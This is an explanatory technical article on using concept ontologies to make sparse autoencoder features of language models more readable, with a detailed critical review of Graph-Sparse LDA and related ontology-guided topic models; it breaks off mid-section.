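# Using concept ontologies to make sparse autoencoder features more readable

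## Sparse autoencoders, ontologies and what makes a feature readable

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break a language model's internal activity into many simpler parts, called features. One feature might respond to Arabic script, another to DNA sequences. Training usually includes no information about how concepts relate, so the features for corgis and dogs end up as unconnected entries in a long list. People have spent decades recording such relations in ontologies, which are graphs whose nodes are named concepts and whose links are the known relations between them.

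An ontology, or a similar hierarchy, might make SAE features easier for people to understand. Graph-Sparse LDA (2014) used a medical ontology to guide which words could be summarised together in a statistical model of text. Whether this approach would also work for SAE features depends partly on how closely a language model's internal representations resemble a graph of words, and researchers disagree about that.

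### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each layer, a language model turns every token of text (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers, the activation vector. The single numbers, or neurons, seldom mean much alone. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition: the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept its own direction, meaning its own combination of neurons. If so, an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ is roughly a sum of a few such directions:

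$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is its activation on this input, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. For any one input, nearly all the activations should be zero.

An SAE learns the directions and the activations together. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an encoder computes the activations $\mathbf{z}$ and a decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

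$$\mathbf{z} = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{pre}) + \mathbf{b}_{enc}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{dec}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{pre}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of $W_{dec}$ are the feature directions, and there are usually far more of them than there are numbers in $\mathbf{x}$: Bricken and colleagues went up to 131,072 features for a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. Training minimises

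$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which sums the absolute values of the activations and so pushes most of them to zero. A larger $\lambda$ makes the code sparser but increases the reconstruction error.

Suppose a sparse autoencoder has three features with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.6, -0.8)$, and its input is $\mathbf{x} = (3, 1)$. Its biases are zero, and the encoder scores each feature by the dot product of its direction with $\mathbf{x}$. The scores are 3, 1 and −2.6. ReLU sets the negative score to zero, so $\mathbf{z} = (3, 1, 0)$, and the decoder rebuilds $(3, 1)$ exactly. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is $0 + 0.1 \times 4 = 0.4$. The L1 penalty shrinks every active feature, including the correct ones, because slightly smaller activations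 lower the total loss. Here, activations of 2.95 and 0.95 give an error of 0.005 and a penalty of 0.39, for a total of 0.395.

Gao and colleagues avoid this with the TopK variant, which keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero:

$$\mathbf{z} = \text{TopK}(W_{enc}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{pre})), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2$$

In the example, $k = 2$ gives a perfect reconstruction, while $k = 1$ keeps only the first feature, which rebuilds $(3, 0)$ and leaves an error of 1. TopK remains in use. For example, *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of how language models reason, uses it to avoid the same shrinkage.

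Neither loss has a term for whether a person can understand a feature. Researchers hope that sparsity will make features understandable as a by-product, and it often does, but this isn't guaranteed. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ could reconstruct every vector perfectly by placing features densely throughout the space, but would be completely uninteresting.

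### Splitting, absorption and the flat list

Researchers usually find out what a feature responds to by collecting the texts on which it is most active and looking for what those texts have in common. They can also check which output words the feature's direction makes more likely. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats these as the two main families of explanation. Both explain one feature at a time, which becomes a problem when several features share a concept.

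Feature splitting occurs when one concept spreads over several narrower features as an SAE's dictionary grows. A small SAE might have one feature that is active on every mention of a dog, while a larger SAE for the same model might have one for corgis, another for greyhounds and a third for the remaining dogs, but none for dogs in general. Bricken and colleagues introduced the term after they found one feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits) in a dictionary of 512 features, three in a dictionary of 4,096 and many more in one of 16,384. The features did not always form a neat tree, because some split at the next size up and others merged.

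Feature absorption is harder to spot. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call one feature the child of another if the parent must be active whenever the child is. Corgi, for example, is a child of dog. In absorption, the dog feature is still active on greyhounds, poodles and dogs of no stated breed, but not on corgis. The corgi feature also represents "dog" in those cases, because one active feature is sparser than two.

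| Text mentions | One feature per concept | After splitting | After absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| a dog, no breed | dog | other dogs | dog |
| a greyhound | dog, greyhound | greyhound | dog, greyhound |
| a corgi | dog, corgi | corgi | corgi |

Chanin and colleagues' most detailed real example comes from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One SAE feature seemed to mark words that start with S, and it classified such words with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). But it was inactive on "short", which the model can spell correctly. A different feature, for variants of "short", was active instead. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the second feature's direction, they almost eliminated its effect on the model's spelling answer, which is good evidence that the narrow feature had been supplying the first-letter information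 in place of the general one. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested.

Splitting is a milder problem than absorption. A reader who wants "dog" can combine the split features, if they can find them, and Chanin and colleagues note that separate features for capital and lower-case L may even be more useful than one. Absorption leaves a feature that looks like "dog" but fails to activate on some dogs, and these exceptions are hard to guess. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), which uses image data, also describes a gradual form of absorption, in which the parent feature's activation falls as the child's rises but does not reach zero.

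A flat SAE, whose training treats all features alike and assumes no relation among them, does not help the reader with either problem. Nothing in the list links "corgi" to "dog", so a person who finds one has no pointer to the other and no reason to suspect that the "dog" feature has a gap. Grandien and colleagues add that anyone who wants to change how a model handles a broad concept has to find and adjust many scattered features at once.

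### What an ontology contains

WordNet is the best-known ontology of everyday English. It groups words into sets of synonyms, each standing for one concept (Miller, 1995). "Leaf" therefore appears several times, as the plant organ, the sheet of paper and the hinged flap of a table. The entry for *Welsh corgi, corgi* has "dog" directly above it and two breeds, Pembroke and Cardigan, below. WordNet covers nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs but leaves out some 300 prepositions, pronouns and determiners. This omission matters because function words account for many of an SAE's features. Bricken and colleagues counted over a hundred features in one SAE that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

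The US National Library of Medicine uses a vocabulary called Medical Subject Headings (MeSH) to index medical literature. The library's *MeSH Tree Structures* page arranges the headings in 16 categories, each with up to 13 levels. For instance, "DiGeorge Syndrome" is under "22q11 Deletion Syndrome", which is under "Abnormalities, Multiple", which is under "Congenital Abnormalities". A heading can appear in several places in the hierarchy.

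ConceptNet is larger and looser. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) presents a version with over 8 million nodes and 21 million links, drawn from sources including volunteers, online games, Wiktionary and WordNet. Its nodes are mostly words that aren't split by meaning, so the metal "lead" and the verb "lead" share a node.

These resources mix several kinds of link, and the differences matter for everything that follows.

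- "Is a kind of" joins corgi to dog. The ConceptNet documentation, which Shen and Kejriwal (2020), in *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base*, reproduce, glosses it as "every A is a B". An ontology with only this relation is a taxonomy.
- Part-whole links join wheel to car, or brim to hat.
- Association links record that two things have something to do with each other. ConceptNet's *corgi* entry places the word under "dog" as a type, but it also lists "fox" and "breed" as merely related.

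Only the relation "is a kind of" supports a firm rule about which features should be active together. A text about a corgi is also about a dog, so the dog feature should be active whenever the corgi feature is. Other relations don't support such a rule. A text about a wheel may also be about a bicycle, but it doesn't have to be, and if a text is about a corgi, there is no reason to expect it to be about foxes.

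MeSH is awkward in this respect because its trees do not mark what kind of relation each link represents. In the anatomy branch, eyelashes sit below eyelids, and eyelids below the eye, so the links run from part to whole. But Nelson, Johnston and Humphreys, in *Relationships in Medical Subject Headings (MeSH)*, give the example of Accident Prevention, which is neither a part nor a kind of accident. It sits under Accidents because a librarian searching for papers on accidents will also want papers on preventing them. The hierarchy is organized around what searchers need, and Nelson and colleagues report that people who tried to use MeSH as a formal language for concepts had only modest success.

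### Structured sparsity and topic models

The mathematics for building a graph into a sparse model is older than SAEs. Bach, Mairal and colleagues (2011) stress in *Structured sparsity through convex optimization* that an ordinary L1 penalty treats each entry separately and ignores any relation between them. Structured sparsity replaces the L1 penalty with a penalty or prior that favours certain patterns of active entries, such as a block that switches on and off together or a run of neighbours in a sequence.

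For a hierarchy, Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, use the rule that an entry may be active only if all its ancestors are:

$$\alpha_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha_k \neq 0 \ \text{ for all } k \in \text{ancestors}(j)$$

To encourage this they give every entry a group $g$, made up of the entry and all its descendants, and penalise the groups:

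$$\Omega(\boldsymbol{\alpha}) = \sum_{g} \omega_g \lVert \boldsymbol{\alpha}_{|g} \rVert$$

The vector $\boldsymbol{\alpha}_{|g}$ keeps only the entries in the group, and $\omega_g$ is a weight. Suppose the norm is the largest absolute value in the group, all weights are 1, and dog has the children corgi and greyhound. If only corgi is active, at strength 1, the dog and corgi groups each add 1 to the penalty, for a total of 2. If dog also becomes active at strength 1, the total stays at 2 because its child is already active. Plain L1 would add another 1.

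Jenatton and colleagues applied this penalty to text as well as images, and there it connects with topic models. A topic model treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a probability distribution over words. In latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the standard version, every word of a document arises in two steps: draw a topic from the document's mixture, then draw a word from that topic. The chance of word $w$ in document $d$ is therefore

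$$p(w \mid d) = \sum_k \theta_{dk}\,\phi_{kw}$$

where $\theta_{dk}$ is the share of topic $k$ in the document and $\phi_{kw}$ is the probability of the word within the topic. If an article is 70% veterinary medicine and 30% pharmacology, and "dog" has probability 0.05 in the first topic and 0.001 in the second, its chance of being the next word is 0.0353. Fitting the model means working backwards from the documents to the mixtures and topics that would best account for them. The "Dirichlet" in the name refers to the priors on both, which can favour documents with few topics and topics with few words. A person then reads a topic through its most probable words, rather as they read a feature through its most activating texts, and has to work out unaided how the words on the list belong together.

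### Readability and faithfulness

Descriptions of features can vary in readability and faithfulness. Readability is how well a person can say what the feature responds to and predict when it will be active. Faithfulness is how well the description matches what the model represents and uses. An ontology seems likely to help with readability, since it supplies names and relations that people already know, but it is much less clear whether it helps with faithfulness.

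A feature's name can be readable but inaccurate. For example, "starts with S" is easy to understand, but it misdescribes a feature that is inactive on "short". Gao and colleagues warn of an "illusion" of interpretability and cite a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" still earned a high score, because the scoring method depended mostly on whether the explanation covered the feature's active cases and hardly penalized false alarms. Readable features can also fail to reveal anything the model has learned. Bricken and colleagues shuffled their model's weights, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. Many of the features were still readable, each active on a single token such as "file" or "nature", but they reflected only the input text.

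A feature can also pick out a real distinction that people are unlikely to have a name for. One of the three base64 features in the 4,096-feature dictionary followed no obvious rule until Bricken and colleagues decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. For this reason, they ask for a sensible account of when a feature is active that also fits the effects of changing its activation on later parts of the model.

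Researchers disagree over whether language models store concepts in a structure resembling an ontology, and over whether added structure makes features easier to read. Some would bind features to concepts chosen in advance, as *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) does with a predefined concept structure. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build parent and child levels into the SAE and leave the concepts that fill them to be learned in training. Others keep the flat dictionary and organise it afterwards, for example by which features tend to be active together. The most sceptical researchers reject word ontologies as a prior because they describe how people sort words and may be a poor guide to what a model computes.

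## The original case: a topic model guided by a medical ontology

The best precedent for guiding a sparse model with an ontology comes from medicine. *Graph-Sparse LDA* (Doshi-Velez, Wallace and Adams, 2014) began with a problem that also affects SAEs: sparsity alone had not made the results readable. A sparse topic model gives most words zero probability in any one topic, but with a vocabulary of thousands of medical terms, a topic may still contain hundreds of words. A clinician asking why a topic is correlated with mortality has to make sense of the whole list.

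Much of such a list is repetitive. "Epilepsy, unspecified", "generalized convulsive epilepsy" and "infantile spasms" are separate diagnoses in a hospital's records, but the underlying ontology places all three under epilepsy. Graph-Sparse LDA replaces the list with a few concept-words. Each concept-word is an ontology term that represents itself, its ancestors and its descendants in a topic.

### The unguided model

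Graph-Sparse LDA builds on a model called LIDA, which Archambeau, Lakshminarayanan and Bouchard first presented in 2011 and describe in *Latent IBP Compound Dirichlet Allocation* (2015). Ordinary LDA gives every topic some share of every document, however small, and every word some probability in every topic. LIDA first draws a mask of ones and zeros, then divides the probability among only the entries marked one. The prior on the masks is a version of the Indian Buffet Process (IBP), which favours masks that are mostly zeros and sets no limit on the number of topics.

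LIDA masks both the topics in a document and the words in a topic. An earlier method, the focused topic model, masked only the topics in a document (*Bayesian Nonparametrics in Topic Modeling*, 2015). LIDA was a demanding comparison for Graph-Sparse LDA because it already favored short topics. But it treats the words as unrelated, so it can't shorten a topic by replacing several specific terms with one general term.

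### Adding a layer of concept-words

Graph-Sparse LDA keeps both masks and adds a step between the topic and the word. A "document" here can be a patient's record, with diagnoses as its words, or an abstract, with its subject terms as words. Each word arises in three steps:

1. Draw a topic $k$ from the document's mixture of topics, which is row $n$ of a matrix $B$.
2. Draw a concept-word $c$ from the topic's distribution over concept-words, which is row $k$ of a matrix $A$.
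3. Draw the observed word $w$ from the concept-word's distribution over words, which is row $c$ of a matrix $P$.

The chance that a word in document $n$ is $w$ is therefore

$$p(w \mid n) = \sum_k B_{nk} \sum_c A_{kc}\, P_{cw} = (BAP)_{nw}$$

Ordinary LDA has a single matrix of word probabilities in place of the product $AP$. Splitting that matrix in two allows $A$ to be very sparse while $AP$ still covers many words.

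The sparsity of $A$ comes from its mask. Each concept-word $c$ has its own probability $\rho_c$ of being switched on in a topic, and the topic's probability is then spread over the concept-words that are on:

$$\rho_c \sim \text{Beta}(\gamma_A / V,\, 1), \qquad \bar{A}_{kc} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(\rho_c), \qquad A_k \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\bar{A}_k \odot \alpha_A \mathbf{1})$$

Here $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $\gamma_A$ and $\alpha_A$ are settings. If $\gamma_A$ were 5 and the vocabulary had 3,626 terms, each term would have a prior chance of about 0.14% of being on in a given topic, so a topic would have about five concept-words before the model was fitted to any data.

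The ontology comes in only through $P$:

$$P_c \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\mathcal{O}_c \odot \alpha_P \mathbf{1})$$

The entry $\mathcal{O}_{cw}$ is 1 if $w$ is $c$ itself, one of its ancestors or one of its descendants, and 0 otherwise. The concept-word "epilepsy" can thus produce "infantile spasms", which is below it, or "disorders of the central nervous system", which is above it, but not "autistic disorder", which is in another branch. The data determine the size of the entries of $P$ that the ontology allows to be non-zero.

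Suppose one topic covers four diagnoses, and that the three kinds of epilepsy make up 40% of it.

| | Autistic disorder | Epilepsy | Convulsive epilepsy | Infantile spasms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic in LIDA | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Topic in Graph-Sparse LDA (row of $A$) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Words produced by "epilepsy" (row of $P$) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If "autistic disorder" produces only itself, multiplying the second row by $P$ gives the first row, with $0.40 \times 0.40 = 0.16$ for epilepsy and $0.40 \times 0.30 = 0.12$ for each of the others. Both models predict the same diagnoses with the same probabilities, but a reader sees only two entries in the guided topic, compared with four in the LIDA topic.

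If $P$ is the identity matrix, every concept-word produces only itself, so $AP = A$ and Graph-Sparse LDA becomes LIDA.

Graph-Sparse LDA uses its hierarchy differently from Jenatton and colleagues, whose rule lets an entry be active only if all its ancestors are. In Graph-Sparse LDA, a topic can contain "epilepsy" without "disorders of the central nervous system", and the sparse prior on $A$ favours using one of them where one is enough. Parent and child are alternative labels for the same thing, and the reader infers the missing parent from the graph.

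### Why sampling needs help to find short topics

Fitting the model means finding values of $B$, $A$ and $P$ that are probable given the data. The standard method is Gibbs sampling, which redraws one group of unknowns at a time while holding the others fixed. In each round, the sampler assigns every recorded word to a topic and a concept-word, then redraws the masks. It can switch off a concept-word in a topic only if it has just assigned no word in any document to that pair.

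This almost never happens with a lot of data. Suppose a topic accounts for 1,000 records of convulsive epilepsy, and each has only a 1% chance of being assigned to the narrow concept-word "convulsive epilepsy" instead of to "epilepsy". The chance that none is assigned to the narrow one is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000, so the superfluous entry stays in the topic round after round.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore add larger steps that change $A$ and $P$ together. They use the Metropolis-Hastings method, which proposes new values $A'$ and $P'$ and accepts them with probability

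$$a = \min\left(1,\ \frac{L'}{L} \times \frac{\pi'}{\pi} \times \frac{q_{\text{back}}}{q_{\text{forward}}}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the likelihood, the probability of the data under the current matrices, and $\pi$ is the prior probability of $A$ and $P$. Primes mark the proposed values. The last ratio compares the chance of proposing the reverse change with the chance of proposing this one. The ratio $\pi'/\pi$ is larger when the proposed topic is sparser. But the likelihood is a product over every recorded word, so in a large dataset the likelihood ratio outweighs the other terms. If a proposal lowered the probability of each of 10,000 words by a tenth of a percent, the likelihood ratio would be about 0.00005.

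The solution is to propose changes that leave the likelihood almost unchanged. The sampler picks a topic and a concept-word at random, then proposes either a merge or a split. A merge moves all the probability in the concept-word's subtree onto the concept-word. A split spreads the concept-word's probability at random over its descendants. In the example, a merge at "epilepsy" would turn the LIDA row, (0.60, 0.16, 0.12, 0.12), into (0.60, 0.40, 0, 0).

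On its own this merge would fail. If "epilepsy" still produced only itself, the new topic would give infantile spasms a probability of zero, and any patient with that diagnosis would count decisively against it. So the sampler also looks for a matrix $\hat{P}$ that makes up for the change, by minimising

$$\lVert AP - A'\hat{P} \rVert_F^2$$

This is the sum of the squared differences between the old and new word probabilities. Each row of $\hat{P}$ must add up to 1 and be consistent with the ontology. The sampler then draws $P'$ from a distribution centred closely on the solution. In the example, the row (0, 0.40, 0.30, 0.30) makes $A'P'$ equal to $AP$, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The prior, which gives fewer entries a higher probability, can now affect the outcome.

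An exact solution won't always exist, because all topics share the same $P$. A second topic, about neurology in infancy, might have probabilities of 0.05 for epilepsy, 0.05 for convulsive epilepsy and 0.30 for infantile spasms. Merging these into "epilepsy" would need a row of (0.125, 0.125, 0.75) for the three diagnoses, which conflicts with the row that suits the first topic. The second topic would probably keep a separate entry for infantile spasms. This helps the reader, because specific terms tend to remain where a topic departs from the usual mix.

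### Three tests against LIDA

Doshi-Velez and colleagues compared the two models on one artificial dataset and two real ones. For each, they ran the samplers for 250 iterations and held out a random 1% of the data to test prediction.

The artificial data had a vocabulary of 31 words arranged in a binary tree, and three topics with one concept-word each. A concept-word gave 90% of its probability to itself and its descendants and 10% to its ancestors. Across 20 versions of the problem, each with 1,000 documents, Graph-Sparse LDA found much sparser topics than LIDA and predicted the held-out data somewhat better. Since the data came from the same tree and the same kind of process that Graph-Sparse LDA assumes, this test mainly confirms that the method can recover such a structure when it exists.

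The first real dataset recorded how often each of 3,804 patients with autism spectrum disorder had received each of 3,626 diagnoses by the age of 15. The ontology was ICD-9-CM, a hierarchy of diagnosis codes, and doctors could record a diagnosis at any level. Graph-Sparse LDA used 6 concept-words to describe a topic linking autism, intellectual disability and epilepsy. The corresponding LIDA topic had 119 diagnoses.

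| Concept-word | Weight in the topic | Related diagnoses in the LIDA topic |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic disorder, current or active state | 0.333 | 1 |
| Epilepsy and recurrent seizures | 0.203 | 15 |
| Other convulsions | 0.131 | 2 |
| Down's syndrome | 0.055 | 1 |
| Intellectual disability | 0.046 | 1 |
| Other disorders of the central nervous system | 0.040 | 31 |

The contrast between 6 and 119 is somewhat misleading, because the shorter, guided topic is similar to the other topic but not the same. The last column adds up to 51, and some diagnoses count twice because epilepsy is itself a disorder of the central nervous system, so more than half of the 119 diagnoses have no counterpart among the six concept-words. Down's syndrome has a weight of 0.055 in the guided topic, but the only related diagnosis in the other topic, an unspecified chromosome anomaly, has a probability of 0.001. The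 six weights also add up to only 0.81, although Doshi-Velez and colleagues list them as the guided topic's only non-zero entries.

The second real dataset consisted of 1,218 abstracts that researchers had already screened for a systematic review of calcium-channel blockers, a class of heart drugs. The abstracts had 5,347 different MeSH terms in total, with about 23 per abstract. A sample topic from the guided model had 21 concept-words, while the similar LIDA topic had 90 terms. In the guided topic, "Double-Blind Method" had a weight of 0.565, "Calcium Channel Blockers" 0.110 and "Angina Pectoris" 0.095. In the LIDA topic, "Calcium Channel Blockers" had a probability of only 0.022, and individual drugs such as felodipine and mibefradil were listed separately. Someone looking for blinded trials of these drugs could recognize the subject almost directly from the guided topic.

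This brevity did little or no harm to prediction. In the conference version, Doshi-Velez, Wallace and Adams (2015) plot the difference in held-out log-likelihood between Graph-Sparse LDA and LIDA, divided by its mean, with positive values favouring Graph-Sparse LDA. The values range from about −0.02 to 0.06 on the artificial data, −0.015 to 0.02 on the autism data and −0.03 to 0.03 on the abstracts. They call Graph-Sparse LDA slightly better on autism and on a par with LIDA on the abstracts. The held-out sets were small (1% of the abstracts' MeSH terms is roughly 280), and each real dataset had only five runs. These figures show no clear loss in prediction, but more data would be needed to establish a real advantage.

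### Whether the short lists are easier to understand

Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe the guided topics as much more interpretable, but they measured the number of non-zero entries in $A$, and a low number doesn't guarantee a readable topic.

The root of the tree shows why. Every term descends from it, so the rules allow the concept-word "disease" to produce any diagnosis. In the epilepsy example, a topic with the single entry "disease" could reproduce all four probabilities if the "disease" row of $P$ were (0.60, 0.16, 0.12, 0.12). This topic would be shorter than the one with two entries, but the reader would learn nothing from it. The problem is limited because all topics share $P$, and a single row for "disease" can't fit several different topics. The published topics do use informative, middle-level terms, but counting entries would not distinguish them from uninformative ones.

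The count also leaves out $P$. To know exactly what "epilepsy" means in a topic, a reader has to look up its row, which may have many entries. For a single topic, the guided model saves nothing, because the three kinds of epilepsy take three entries in LIDA, and one in $A$ plus three in $P$ in the guided model. It saves entries when topics share concepts. If ten topics contained the same mix, LIDA would need 30 entries and Graph-Sparse LDA 13. Ignoring $P$ is often reasonable, because experts already know that infantile spasms are a form of epilepsy. Doshi-Velez and colleagues call the correlations within a concept "presumably unsurprising" and expect to find new information in the correlations between concepts. How well that works depends on whether a row of $P$ matches what the reader expects from the concept's name, and they didn't test this.

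It is also unclear how much of the gain required the new model. LIDA did not use the ontology, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues acknowledge, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the extra information from the benefit of this way of using it. A simpler approach would be to group related diagnoses before fitting an ordinary sparse topic model. In an earlier clinical study, *Comorbidity Clusters in Autism Spectrum Disorders*, Doshi-Velez, Ge and Kohane (2014) similarly reduced 6,905 diagnosis codes to 802 ready-made categories before they looked for groups of patients. With categories like these, LIDA would have had far fewer near-duplicates to list. However, grouping in advance fixes the level of detail for every topic, whereas Graph-Sparse LDA can use "epilepsy" in one topic and "infantile spasms" in another. Only a direct comparison could show how much this flexibility helps.

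A comparison with a shuffled ontology, which keeps the shape of the graph but assigns concepts to the wrong nodes, would also have been informative. A shuffled tree still gives each concept-word a set of words to cover, so some of the reduction in length might remain even though the names no longer made sense. Without this control, we can't separate the effect of medical knowledge from the effect of an extra layer with many free parameters.

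The evidence from people consists of one opinion and one comparison with clinical findings. A professional systematic reviewer told Doshi-Velez and colleagues that the shorter topics would be more useful than LIDA's for finding evidence. The reviewer has relevant expertise, but they report no task in which people used the topics. They also didn't run a word-intrusion test, in which people try to spot a word that doesn't belong in a topic.

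The clinical findings came from the study by Doshi-Velez, Ge and Kohane, which identified a subgroup of 120 patients in which 77.5% had seizures and 60% had intellectual disability. The topic with autism, epilepsy and intellectual disability fits this subgroup well. However, the two studies share a first author and both used records from Boston Children's Hospital, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The agreement also concerns the topic's content, and the LIDA topic contained very similar diagnoses, so it can't show that one topic is easier to read than the other.

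### A later model with a matched control

Some of the missing evidence comes from a related model, treeLFA. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used it in *Topic modeling identifies novel genetic loci associated with multimorbidities in UK Biobank* to look for diseases that tend to occur in the same people. It uses a prior based on the ICD-10 hierarchy, rather than concept-words, to make closely related diseases more likely to have similar probabilities within a topic. The important difference in the experiment is that the researchers also ran flatLFA, the same model with an uninformative flat tree.

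In simulations, a correct tree helped most when data were scarce. With 2,500 patients, the average error in a disease's probability was 0.012 with the tree and 0.025 without it. With 5,000 patients, the errors were 0.009 and 0.011. When Zhang and colleagues supplied an incorrect tree, treeLFA performed about as well as flatLFA, which uses no tree.

They then applied both models to 436 diagnosis codes from UK Biobank, a large health study. Of the 40 topics they kept from each model, 32 were nearly the same with and without the tree, and the model with the tree made somewhat better predictions overall. Graph-Sparse LDA lacked this kind of control. The comparison suggests that an ontology modestly changes which patterns a topic model finds when data are plentiful. It provides little evidence about whether an ontology makes those patterns easier to describe, because each treeLFA topic is still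 a list of probabilities for individual diseases.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues make a similar robustness claim for their own model. They say that if the ontology doesn't fit, $A$ will be less sparse but the model will still predict well. This is plausible for prediction but less reassuring about readability, because a concept-word can have a familiar name and an unexpected row in $P$.

### Expert knowledge in other topic models

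Earlier topic models than Graph-Sparse LDA also used expert knowledge about words, but most used it to change the topics themselves. In *Incorporating Domain Knowledge into Topic Modeling via Dirichlet Forest Priors*, Andrzejewski, Zhu and Craven (2009) let a user specify two kinds of preference. A Must-Link is a preference for two words to have similar probabilities in every topic, whether high or low. A Cannot-Link is a preference that no topic give both words a high probability. The user sets the strength of these preferences with a number $\eta$. At $\eta = 1$ they have no effect and the model is ordinary LDA, while at higher values it takes more data to override them. In one small artificial example, the data still partly overrode a Must-Link at $\eta = 10$ but not at $\eta = 50$.

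Andrzejewski and colleagues tried this on 18,193 abstracts about yeast genes, with links based on six concepts that combine to form entries in the Gene Ontology. Three were processes, such as transcription, and three were phases, such as initiation. Ordinary LDA scattered the chosen words over many topics. With the links, the model concentrated each concept in a few topics. One topic combined transcription with initiation and gave high probability to relevant words the researchers had not specified, such as "promoter" and "TATA".

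This makes topics more coherent, but the reader still gets a list of words. It also can't express that one term is more general than another, because both kinds of link are symmetric. Graph-Sparse LDA uses the direction of the hierarchy to merge specific terms into a general one. It aims to change how a topic is described while keeping the topic's word probabilities nearly constant.

Other researchers learn a hierarchy of topics from the data. Doshi-Velez and colleagues object that this can make interpretation harder, because each topic is still a distribution over a large vocabulary and the reader must also understand the hierarchy. An ontology has the advantage that experts already know it. *Vectorized Bayesian Inference for Latent Dirichlet-Tree Allocation* (2026) also uses a tree-shaped prior, but places it on the mixture of topics in a document instead of on the words, so that it can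 represent correlations between topics.

### Why medical records suited the method

One reason the problem was much easier than it would be for ordinary text is that the observed words were already ontology terms. Doctors had chosen each diagnosis from ICD-9-CM, and annotators had chosen each subject heading from MeSH, so Doshi-Velez and colleagues knew which node of the graph every word belonged to. They suggest WordNet as an ontology for general text but don't test it. Using WordNet, someone would first have to decide which meaning each use of a word such as "leaf" has.

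The second is that much of the variation came from people choosing different levels of detail. A family doctor may record "epilepsy" for a patient whose neurologist would record "convulsive epilepsy, intractable". An annotator may file a trial under "antiviral agents" or under the narrower "anti-retroviral agents". In such cases, one underlying concept has several possible labels above and below it in the hierarchy. $P$ allows for this kind of variation, so the ontology described, at least in part, the process that had generated the data.

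MeSH could work here despite its mixture of relations because Graph-Sparse LDA only requires terms on the same branch to be plausible substitutes, which is a weaker condition than requiring each term to be a kind of its parent. For example, an annotator might choose either "Accidents" or "Accident Prevention" for a paper on preventing accidents, even though neither is a kind of the other.

SAE features have neither advantage. They come without labels, so someone has to establish which ontology term, if any, a feature corresponds to before the ontology can constrain it. When a "corgi" feature and a "dog" feature are active on different texts, the difference depends on what the language model represents and how the SAE divided it up, not on two annotators choosing different levels of detail for the same animal.

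## Three ways to carry the ontology over to a sparse autoencoder

In Graph-Sparse LDA, the ontology determines which words can stand in for one another. An SAE has directions and activations instead of words, so it isn't obvious where to apply an ontology. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2026) offers the closest thing to a map between topic models and SAEs. It builds a topic model for vectors and shows that, under three assumptions, fitting this model leads to the ordinary SAE loss.

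### From topics to the SAE loss

An embedding is a vector that a neural network computes to represent a whole text or image. Girrbach and Akata's continuous topic model describes how a document's embedding $\mathbf{x}$ could arise:

1. Draw the document's mixture of topics, $\boldsymbol{\theta} \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\boldsymbol{\alpha})$.
2. Draw the number of contributions, $N \sim \text{Poisson}(\rho)$.
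3. For each contribution $n$, draw a topic $t$ from $\boldsymbol{\theta}$, then a direction $\mathbf{v}_n \sim \mathcal{N}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_t, \Sigma_t)$ and a positive strength $g_n$ from a Gamma distribution.
4. Add up the contributions and some noise: $\mathbf{x} = \sum_n g_n \mathbf{v}_n + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$, with $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$.

Ordinary LDA draws a topic and then a word from that topic. Here the second draw gives a small vector, and the document is the sum of these vectors rather than a bag of words. Each topic has a typical direction $\boldsymbol{\mu}_k$ instead of a list of word probabilities.

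Three assumptions turn this into an SAE. First, a document consists of very many very small contributions, meaning that $\rho$ goes to infinity and the Gamma shape parameter $\alpha_0$ goes to zero while their product approaches a constant $\kappa$. Second, the directions within a topic don't vary ($\Sigma_k \to 0$), so every contribution from topic $k$ points along $\boldsymbol{\mu}_k$. Third, once the mixture is known, the total strength of one topic is independent of the total strength of another.

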